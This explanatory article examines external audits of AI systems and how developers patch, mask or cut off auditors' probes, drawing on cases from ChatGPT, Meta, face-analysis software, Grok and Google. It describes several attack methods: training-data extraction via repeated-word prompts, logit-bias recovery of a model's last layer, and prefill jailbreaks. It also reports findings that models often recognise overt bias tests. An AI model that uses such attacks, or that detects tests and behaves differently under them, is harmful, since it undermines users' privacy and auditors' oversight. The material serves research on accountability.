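# External Auditing of AI Systems When Developers Can Patch the Probes

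## What an outside audit measures and what a developer can change

External auditing of an AI system means testing it from outside the company that builds it and holding that company accountable for the results. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on computers their developers control. Anyone can send such a system a question over the internet, but only the developer holds the weights, the learned numbers that turn a question into an answer. The developer also decides what other processing happens between the question and the answer, and can change the system at any time, including the day after an auditor publishes. If a fault then stops appearing, the developer may have removed it or only hidden it, and an outside auditor may be unable to tell which.

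### Who audits, and with what access

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. The engineers who built a system therefore cannot audit it, though a separate team in the same company can. A study of bias in language models generally is not an audit, because it has no named target. To serve accountability, the findings should inform a judgement about the system, such as whether a company must change or withdraw it.

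Regulators, law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and academics all do this work, and the field has no agreed names for them. Birhane and colleagues count an assessor paid by the developer as an internal auditor because the two are bound by a contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same assessor an external auditor, and counts regulators, journalists and non-profits whom the company did not hire as third parties. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) adds users and affected communities to the third parties, while *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that work by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally considered auditing. For the problem of patching, whether the developer hired the assessor matters more than the label. Neither kind of assessor controls the system under test, but a hired one must also work within the scope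 set by the contract. An uninvited assessor can choose the target freely but, as Birhane and colleagues note, struggles to get information and may face retaliation from the company.

Auditors' access also varies. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With access to internals, the auditor can inspect some or all of the weights and the calculations that produce an answer. With access to documents and staff, the auditor can examine material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, and interview the people who made the decisions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside evaluators of the leading models had only black-box access in December 2025. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information, and they write that no such auditing exists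 yet.

### What a probe measures

A probe is one or more prompts that an auditor designs to reveal a particular property of a model. The channel is how the probe reaches the model and how the result comes back. It may be a chat window or an API, which lets other software send prompts. It may also be a particular setting or the token probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next piece of text is.

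One common probe is the name swap. Before language models existed, economists sent employers pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and counted the replies. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) applied the method to GPT-4 and several other models of the time. They wrote 42 prompt templates asking for advice about a person, such as what to offer for a used bicycle or what starting salary to propose. They filled each template with 40 names and repeated every combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers. Names that Americans associate with white men received the most favourable numbers, and names they associate with Black women received the least favourable.

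An audit result describes how a system answered certain questions, through a certain channel, over a certain period. Some of the variation in it is noise, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a measurement in which a medical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. An auditor has to measure that baseline before interpreting a difference as bias. Young and Matthews also complain that most audits of commercial models describe an "unversioned endpoint", an address that serves whatever model the company is running at the time.

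The 2024 findings may not carry over to current models either. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 name-swap requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 differences they had planned to test was statistically significant. They could not rule out a small penalty when models rank loan applicants side by side. The example that follows is invented and does not describe any current product.

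### The path of a prompt through a deployed system

Suppose a company offers a chatbot for questions about money. An auditor writes 500 questions in which a borrower gives a name, an income, existing debts and the size of a car loan, and asks what interest rate to accept. The auditor sends each question twice, once with a name that most Americans read as white and once with a name that most read as Black. The chatbot advises accepting 7.1% on average for the white names and 7.9% for the Black names. Re-running identical questions moves the averages by only about 0.1 points, so random variation doesn't explain the 0.8-point gap.

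The responses in an outside audit come from a deployed system, a series of parts that includes the model, though the auditor would like to attribute them to the model itself. The developer can intervene at every part. The order of the parts differs between products, and some checks run at more than one point.

The response to an auditor's question can depend on the interface used. When a safety check blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, the Claude apps often pass it to a less capable model by default and show a notice, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Through the API, the request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback. The response can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a stricter mode in which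 the model refuses a wider range of security-related requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into permitted and not permitted. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and on everything else the model reads, including files and search results. A filter can block or divert a question, and a developer could also make it rewrite the question. The system then adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words. The developer can edit these instructions without changing the model.

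A router may decide which model answers a prompt. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model behind one router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this", and OpenAI keeps retraining it on signals from live use. Users who reach their usage limit get smaller versions of both models. OpenAI later also used the router for safety, sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to reasoning models (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). The head of ChatGPT said that the switch happens message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). With such a router, the two prompts in a name-swap pair could reach different models.

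The weights then produce the answer. The developer can train them further, swap in another version, or leave them alone and use a steering vector, which pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs. Anthropic listed steering vectors among the hidden limits it placed on some requests to Claude Fable 5, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. It later apologised and promised to make the limits visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

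The output filter comes last. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it or let it continue.

The table shows what a developer could do at each point about the loan questions.

| Point on the path | What happens there | A change that would alter the audit's result |
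|---|---|---|
| Interface | The question comes in and the answer goes out | Limit bulk requests, or stop returning token probabilities |
| Input filter | A classifier checks the question | Delete names from loan questions |
| System prompt | The model receives standing instructions | Add a line telling it to ignore names |
| Router | Software picks the model that answers | Send loan questions to a more careful model |
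| Weights | The model computes the answer | Train further on name-swapped loan cases |
| Output filter | A classifier checks the answer | Replace every quoted rate with one standard range |

An auditor with black-box access reads only the text that leaves the last stage. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists the inability to study the filters apart from the model among the main limits of such audits. Developers can study the two separately. OpenAI ran many of its own safety tests of GPT-6 Astra with the production safeguards off, to see how the model behaves by itself, and ran others with them on. It also gave the outside firms it engaged to attack the safeguards a special API that showed which stage had blocked a request, information that a journalist with an ordinary account does not get.

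### Repair, masking and a closed channel

A patch is any change the developer makes after which a probe no longer gives its earlier result. Suppose the auditor publishes the loan finding with all 500 questions and runs the test again two months later.

A repair is a patch that removes the underlying property. For example, the company may have trained the model further until names made no difference to its advice. In that case, the gap falls to zero on the 500 questions and also for customers who ask about a mortgage, write in Spanish or upload a payslip with their name at the top.

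Or the company may have written an input filter that recognises the auditor's phrasing and deletes the name before the model reads the question. The re-run again shows no gap, but the customer with the payslip still hears 7.9%. This is masking, in which the patch stops the probe from showing the property but leaves the property in place. Recognising a probe can be easy. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what these had been for, the models identified openly built bias tests 89% of the time without any hint, but disguised versions only 2% of the time. Masking can also happen when the developer has no particular audit in mind. Salinas and colleagues used names because GPT-4 often refused to answer, or ignored the rest of the prompt, when they stated a person's race. Those guarded replies hid a disparity that appeared when they used names instead.

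The company can also withhold the data a probe relies on. For example, the auditor might use token probabilities, which show in a single request how much weight the model puts on "7" and how much on "8". If the company stops returning them, the probe no longer produces a number, even though customers get the same advice as before. The auditor can go back to asking each question many times and averaging the replies, but this costs more and is possible only if the company's usage limits allow it.

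Let *r*(*x*, *a*) be the rate that the system advises on question *x* under name *a*, and let the gap between names *a* and *b* be the average of *r*(*x*, *b*) − *r*(*x*, *a*) over a set of questions. The auditor computes this gap on the audit set, the questions used to score the system, but wants to know the gap on the questions customers ask. Before anyone has seen the audit set, the audit gap is fair evidence about the customer gap, so far as the questions resemble each other. A repair brings both gaps to zero, while masking brings only the audit gap to zero. If the channel is closed, the auditor can't compute the audit gap, and the customer gap stays the same.

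The developer can measure both. In spring 2025, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered users excessively. OpenAI first withdrew that version and edited the system prompt of the version still in use, then trained GPT-5 to flatter less, noting that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than training. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early trials on live traffic, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. An outsider could have built something like the fixed test, but the live figures, which are better evidence of a repair, required access to users' conversations.

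Some patches fix a product but only mask the problem in its underlying model. If the loan company deletes names from every conversation about money, regardless of who starts it or how they phrase it, the chatbot no longer advises people differently because of their names. The underlying model would still do so, and a bank that bought it through the API without the filter would have the same problem. Whether the company has fixed the problem depends on whether the audit was of the chatbot or the model, so the auditor has to decide which before testing.

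### Why a patch need not be meant to deceive

Developers constantly change their systems for reasons unrelated to auditors, such as preventing misuse. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could help someone build a biological weapon, so at launch it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules behind the classifier that blocked these questions and retrained it, which cut the diversions by about 85% in its own tests. An auditor who put the same health questions to Fable 5 before and after that August update could have received answers from two different models because the filter had become more precise.

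Developers have a security reason to act fast. OpenAI asks the firms that attack its safeguards to submit full records of their attempts, so it can reproduce the weaknesses and fix them quickly. A company that left a working attack open so researchers could repeat their experiment would put its users and the public at risk. Privacy protections can also change a probe's results. Once GPT-5 in ChatGPT has read from a linked service such as a user's email, OpenAI restricts its web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that a malicious site cannot extract the private data. A probe that depends on live web pages would give a different result after that point.

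*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) compares the auditor's position with the diesel scandal, a case of deliberate cheating in which a car's computer detected the test bench and cut engine power to fake a clean result. The paper adds that any method for making a model fairer can also be used to manipulate an audit. A developer can do this by applying the correction only to the auditor's questions, so the technique alone does not show whether the developer meant to cheat.

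A company can produce a zero in the second loan test by retraining its model in good faith or by building a filter to beat the auditor. It can also do so unintentionally, if its privacy team, unaware of the audit, starts stripping names from questions in a standard format. The auditor's inference is equally hard in all three cases. Intent may matter a great deal to a regulator deciding on a penalty, but the auditor cannot use it to predict what rate the next customer will be quoted. This also hurts the company that made an honest repair, because a clean result on published questions does not distinguish it from the other two.

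## What happened after researchers and regulators revealed their probes

The loan chatbot is fictional, but real companies have changed their systems after learning how outsiders were testing them. In a few cases, someone retested the system or obtained records of what the company had done. Two of the best documented cases involve Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One concerns an archive of advertisements and the other a news feed, and Meta had the same control over both as a developer has over its chatbot.

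### ChatGPT's training data

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, and users who extract it may obtain private details or copyrighted work. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this text outsiders could recover from various models. Under the standard tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, seemed to have memorised almost nothing and looked 50 times more private than any earlier model.

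The researchers then found that when they asked the model to repeat a single word endlessly, it complied for a while and then drifted into unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. One reply contained a real email address and phone number. To check for copying, they gathered about nine terabytes of public web text and looked for matches of at least 50 tokens in a row (a token is a short piece of text, often a whole word). They recovered more than ten thousand training examples for $200 in fees, and estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many. With this prompt, the model produced training text 150 times more often than in normal use.

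The researchers told OpenAI about their findings on 30 August 2023 and published them on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a fix. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account by two Dropbox security engineers, reports that OpenAI began refusing prompts containing one token repeated many times around the time of publication. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reported that ChatGPT also began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms.

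Breitenbach and Wood tried again in January 2024 with repeated two-token sequences instead of single tokens, and the filter did not block them. GPT-3.5 responded with text from the public manual of a software tool, including four stretches of 11 to 43 tokens that matched the manual. GPT-4, a newer model not covered in the original paper, produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. The engineers reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. By 29 January a second filter was blocking the longer sequences too. OpenAI confirmed that both findings were real vulnerabilities and allowed Dropbox to publish them.

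The original researchers had warned of something like this in a post that accompanied their paper, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of it. Here the vulnerability is that the model memorises text and that a user can push it out of its trained chat behaviour, and the exploit is the repeated-word prompt. A filter for repeated words blocks the exploit but leaves the memorised text in the weights. They compared such a filter to a firewall that drops any web request containing one particular destructive database command, while the database remains open to other attacks.

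As with the loan chatbot, whether OpenAI's filters count as masking or repair depends on what the audit is testing. They were masking if the auditor was asking whether the model had memorised personal data, but a partial repair if the question was whether an ordinary customer could extract that data for $200. The repair was partial because the filters did not block every attack. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, describes two different attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products. The filters also hindered research, because researchers could no longer use the repeated-word prompt to test whether a later model had memorised less.

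### Scam ads in Meta's Ad Library

Anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword in Meta's public Ad Library. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, such as fraudulent investment schemes and celebrity endorsements faked with AI. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. In December 2025 Reuters used internal documents to describe the company's response in *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*.

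According to the documents, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and the platforms. Staff wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, their searches found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and then none for four consecutive days. A ruling-party legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not require verification. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", and began re-checking every ad that appeared in a new library search.

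Meta denies that any of this was misleading. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company removes the ads from its systems altogether, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone is right that each deleted ad can no longer defraud anyone, but clean search results don't show that few scam ads remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' searches find 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators see no scam ads while 97% of them keep running. The searches were a reasonable sample of all scam ads only as long as nobody was singling out the ads they returned for deletion. User reports are a better measure, because Meta's staff cannot choose which users complain. But the 50% figure comes from Meta and reflects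 everything the company did against scams that year, so it is weak evidence of what the search clean-up achieved.

A retest would need keywords that were not on Meta's lists, and Reuters does not report one. The nearest comparison is Taiwan, which made advertiser verification compulsory and threatened a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam ad. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads then fell by 96%, though it also introduced a scanning system and a portal for citizens' reports. In its own tests, Meta found that verification had a smaller immediate effect, up to 29% in the markets that required it. Its staff also found that ads blocked in Taiwan were reaching users in other countries instead. A regulator who searched only the Taiwanese ads would have seen a real improvement but missed the ads that had moved to other countries.

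### The Facebook feed experiment of 2020

In autumn 2020 a team of academics worked with Meta to study how Facebook's news feed affected users during the US presidential election. According to UT Austin's announcement of the results, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics negotiated terms under which Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings.

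One experiment, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A randomly chosen group of users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the normal, algorithmically ranked feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some readers concluded that the algorithm was protecting people from misinformation, or at least doing little harm.

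But the control group's feed changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election. These temporary "break-glass" measures, as Meta called them, were meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The *Science* paper did not mention them, although it did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have given different results.

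Because the 2020 election could not be repeated, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of news links that Meta had given to researchers. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period beginning on 3 November, election day. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59% of the chronological feed's, a difference of 41%. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, it would have been roughly 78% of the chronological feed's without them, a difference of 22%. The fall began about 40 days into the 90-day experiment, so on these assumptions the true difference would lie between 22% and 41%.

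Even that range is uncertain, because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election misinformation could also have affected the 24% estimate. Still, randomising their users, registering their plan in advance and securing the right to publish did not protect the academics from a change to the system they were comparing against. Meta had no duty to register its changes, and the public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 took effect or what each one did.

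Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to improve its image, though they do not accuse Meta of tampering with the study. They also cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later withdrew the emergency measures for the sake of growth. If so, the published result described a feed that most users never had outside the election period.

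### The second audit of face-analysis software

In other cases, companies have responded to an audit by improving their products. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In May 2017, the products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later.

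IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days. Microsoft said that it had changed its training data and testing practices, and IBM also stressed the role of training data. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled worst and best.

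| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5 |

For the three companies in the first audit, the error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The contrast suggests that being named pushed companies to act, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start.

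The three companies could have repaired their software or just fitted it to the test. The auditors had not given the test photographs to any company or released them publicly, which made it harder to train on the exact images. However, their paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17% on the original photographs. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer.

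*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provided better evidence by testing Microsoft's and Amazon's products on new faces in October 2019. The test used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally between darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. On gender, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was now 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had also been publicly audited by then. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, a third company that had never been publicly audited. The improvement therefore extended beyond the original photographs. But on age, which neither earlier audit had tested, the gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the task that the auditors publicise.

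The celebrity test has weaknesses in both directions. Microsoft's software could name 98.7% of the celebrities, so it already knew most of the faces and might have done worse on strangers. The age gap is also hard to interpret, because estimating age is a harder task and nobody had measured that gap earlier. Even so, the best reading is that the companies repaired gender labelling but did much less to improve age estimation for darker-skinned women. A customer would have been wrong to take "the bias is fixed" as a statement about the whole product.

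### Chatbots and AI search tested again in 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can summon it by mentioning its account in a post, and in late 2025 many were asking it to undress people in photographs. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that the account had generated between 25 December and 1 January. The group's *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* reported that 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. These figures describe what Grok produced for real users, which an audit that sends its own prompts can only estimate.

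X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. An auditor's result could now depend on the country where the test was run.

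AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in the retest on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. Part of that fall may have come from users, who were by then fewer and under public scrutiny and may have stopped asking for such images. The patch covered the channel on X that the auditors had measured and the public could see. On Grok's own website and app, people could still make images far more explicit than anything on X.

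For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then tested the restrictions by asking Grok to alter photographs and telling it that the subjects had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, noted, however, that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of these images.

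xAI has said little about the retests. When Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) asked for comment on the AI Forensics update, an automated reply came back: "legacy media lies". Later in the year, reporters asked about sexualised images of famous women that were still on Grok's website. The companies did not answer, but those images soon disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

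Google made a narrower patch after a *Guardian* investigation into its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In January 2026 the newspaper reported that summaries about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity, so a sick person might think their results were fine. Google removed the summaries for two of the queries the *Guardian* had shown it, but reporters then found that shorter versions of the same questions still triggered them. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reported that several hours after the newspaper published that finding, the reworded queries no longer produced summaries either, though Google still offered to answer the questions in its separate AI Mode. Google told journalists that it does not comment on individual removals and that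 it acts when summaries lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

Removing a misleading medical summary protects the next person who types that question. But the reworded queries were a useful retest only until the *Guardian* printed them. Google then knew about them as well as the originals, so the removal of their summaries could no longer show whether it had fixed the summaries for other blood tests.

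Results on a retest can also improve because the system has stopped giving the kind of answer that the auditors were scoring. The US group States United checked what ChatGPT and Google's AI told voters in September and October 2025, and again in 2026. CyberScoop reported that the share of responses with factual errors fell to zero, from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. A list of links contains few facts to get wrong, so the change of format may partly explain Google's zero. Google may have made the change for reasons unrelated to the audit. When the researchers asked the AI why its output had changed, it mentioned both accuracy and making money from search,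 but a model's answer is poor evidence of its developer's reasons.

### Intent and frequency

A retest measures what a patch covers, not why the developer made it. A narrow filter like OpenAI's first one could come from a company trying to pass a test or from one rushing to stop a privacy leak. The direct evidence of motive in these cases is in Meta's internal documents about the Ad Library, which no search of the library would have revealed. Even there the motives were mixed, since the staff who wanted a better score on the regulators' test got it by deleting fraudulent ads.

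We also can't estimate from these cases how often developers mask a problem instead of repairing it. We know about them because somebody retested the systems, and journalists are more likely to report a patch that failed than one that held, which would make masking look too common. But a retest won't detect a mask that works, which would make masking look too rare. We can't tell from published cases which error is larger, and there is no list of all the audits and subsequent changes from which to calculate a rate.

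A better estimate would require auditors to commit to a retest before they disclose anything, and to publish the results regardless. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch planned something similar in 2024, when it tested chatbots on three German state elections. It sent the companies its findings on the two elections of 1 September, then used the third, on 22 September, to check whether the answers had changed. This design reduces the bias towards dramatic failures. To separate repair from masking, auditors would also need to put fresh questions to the unpatched system, which developers seldom keep available to outsiders.

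## How interface changes and hidden safeguards cut off outside research

In most of the cases above, a company changed its system's answers to particular questions. Developers can also change what outsiders can ask. Researchers have used extra API features to learn things that a reply alone doesn't reveal. Since 2024, developers have removed many of these features from their newest models. Their stated aim is usually to stop competitors from copying the models or users from bypassing the safety training, but auditors lose the features too.

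Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company dates them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 2026.

| Date | New model | What API customers could no longer do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Write the start of the model's answer |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Change how randomly the model picks its words |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Switch off the model's reasoning |
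| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Edit a conversation and keep the model's earlier reasoning (new accounts only) |

### Token probabilities and sampling settings

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities with the text. Some also offer logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the score of a chosen token before the conversion. For example, a researcher can use it to make a model choose between "yes" and "no".

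If every answer in Salinas and colleagues' name-swap study had been a single token, the researchers could have used token probabilities to get more precise results from 1,680 requests instead of 168,000. Probabilities can also expose rare answers. A reply that a model gives once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly be missing from 100 samples, but its first token may appear in the list of probabilities.

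The same features can expose part of the model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. A model's scores for all *v* tokens in its vocabulary are *z* = *Wg*, where *g* is a list of *h* numbers computed from the prompt and *W*, the last layer, is a fixed *v* × *h* table of weights. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so every possible *z* lies in a space of just *h* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *h* complete sets of scores can work out *h* and recover *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

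The API returned only the top few probabilities, so Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to push other tokens into the list, adding a large number *B* to one token's score at a time. From that token's log probability, they subtracted *B* and the log probability of a reference token, which gave the token's original score relative to the reference. They repeated this across the vocabulary. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

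Auditors lose little from a fix that only stops customers from combining the two features, because they can still read the probabilities when they don't apply a bias. Later restrictions went further. According to an article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, OpenAI returns no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Google returns only the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic has never returned any. The main argument for withholding probabilities is that they help with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns more from each output when the probabilities are included.

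Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Auditors lower it to zero to reduce random variation between runs, or raise it to see a wider range of replies. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error for any value except the default. Testing at the default is realistic, since customers of these models can no longer use any other temperature. But an auditor who repeats an old test that used temperature zero is changing both the model and the setting, and has to work out which one caused any difference in the results.

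### Prefilled answers

With prefilling, the user writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. The loan auditor could begin the answer with "The interest rate you should accept is", so that the chatbot gives a number instead of a paragraph of caveats. Safety researchers use prefilling to insert a sentence in which the model agrees to a harmful request, or a record of it misbehaving, and see whether it carries on or corrects itself. Attackers use the same technique to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to ignore its safety training.

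Anthropic gave no reason in its release notes when Opus 4.6 stopped accepting prefills. While Claude 3.5 Sonnet was current, an OpenAI employee had publicly urged Anthropic to disable them. The employee argued that no model resists prefilled jailbreaks perfectly, and that OpenAI had disabled prefilling for safety even though customers liked the control. If all the main developers did the same, the employee reasoned, none would lose customers to a less careful rival, but the longer one held out, the more likely the others were to give up the restriction.

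A small experiment in the same discussion seemed to support this view. The experimenter asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions about dangerous biology after a long series of invented exchanges in which the model answered such questions. Claude declined only 1.5% of the questions when the exchanges carried the API's labels for user and model, but all of them when the exchanges were plain text with "USER" and "ASSISTANT" typed in. However, the invented replies were complete, and OpenAI's API also accepted those, so the experiment is better evidence against letting users invent a conversation's history than against letting them write the start of the model's next reply.

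People also disagreed about whether the benefits of removing prefilling outweighed the drawbacks. One commenter in the discussion explained that Anthropic allowed prefilling partly because it thought its safety classifiers would withstand it. O'Reilly's article similarly suggests screening prefilled text with a classifier, though it also cites a study in which prefill attacks worked very well on leading open-weight models. There is therefore a reasonable case for removing prefilling from ordinary accounts, but it doesn't justify removing it for auditors the developer has already vetted.

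Even where a model still accepts prefills, tests that use them may not measure what researchers want, because the model may notice that somebody else wrote part of its answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They selected two-answer questions on which a model consistently preferred one answer, then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation in three ways. When asked about the text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the prefills that went against its preferences and never flagged an answer it had written itself.

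Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Imitating a model's style might therefore make it flag an auditor's text less often without making its response more natural. In more realistic tests, where the inserted text was a record of the model working on a task, models sometimes disowned the work. How often they did so depended heavily on the dataset, whether the task had succeeded and even hidden formatting.

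Suppose an auditor prefills 100 responses with harmful openings and the model backs out of 60. In some of those cases, it may have backed out because it recognised that it hadn't written the opening. The test would then overstate how often the model recovers in real use, where it writes the harmful opening itself. This would happen even though the API accepted every prefill and the developer had patched nothing.

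### Hidden reasoning and edited conversations

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. An auditor who can read it may learn whether the loan chatbot considered the borrower's name, or whether the model suspected a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned only summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says no setting now returns the full reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and on the newest models customers must ask for it. OpenAI and Google also provide only summaries, and O'Reilly's article adds that OpenAI requires a valid government ID first.

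A summary of the model's reasoning can keep the main steps but omit a passing remark about the borrower's name, and the auditor can't compare the summary with the original. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply may not work. Several Claude models can refuse such requests under a category called "reasoning extraction", which enforces Anthropic's ban on reverse engineering.

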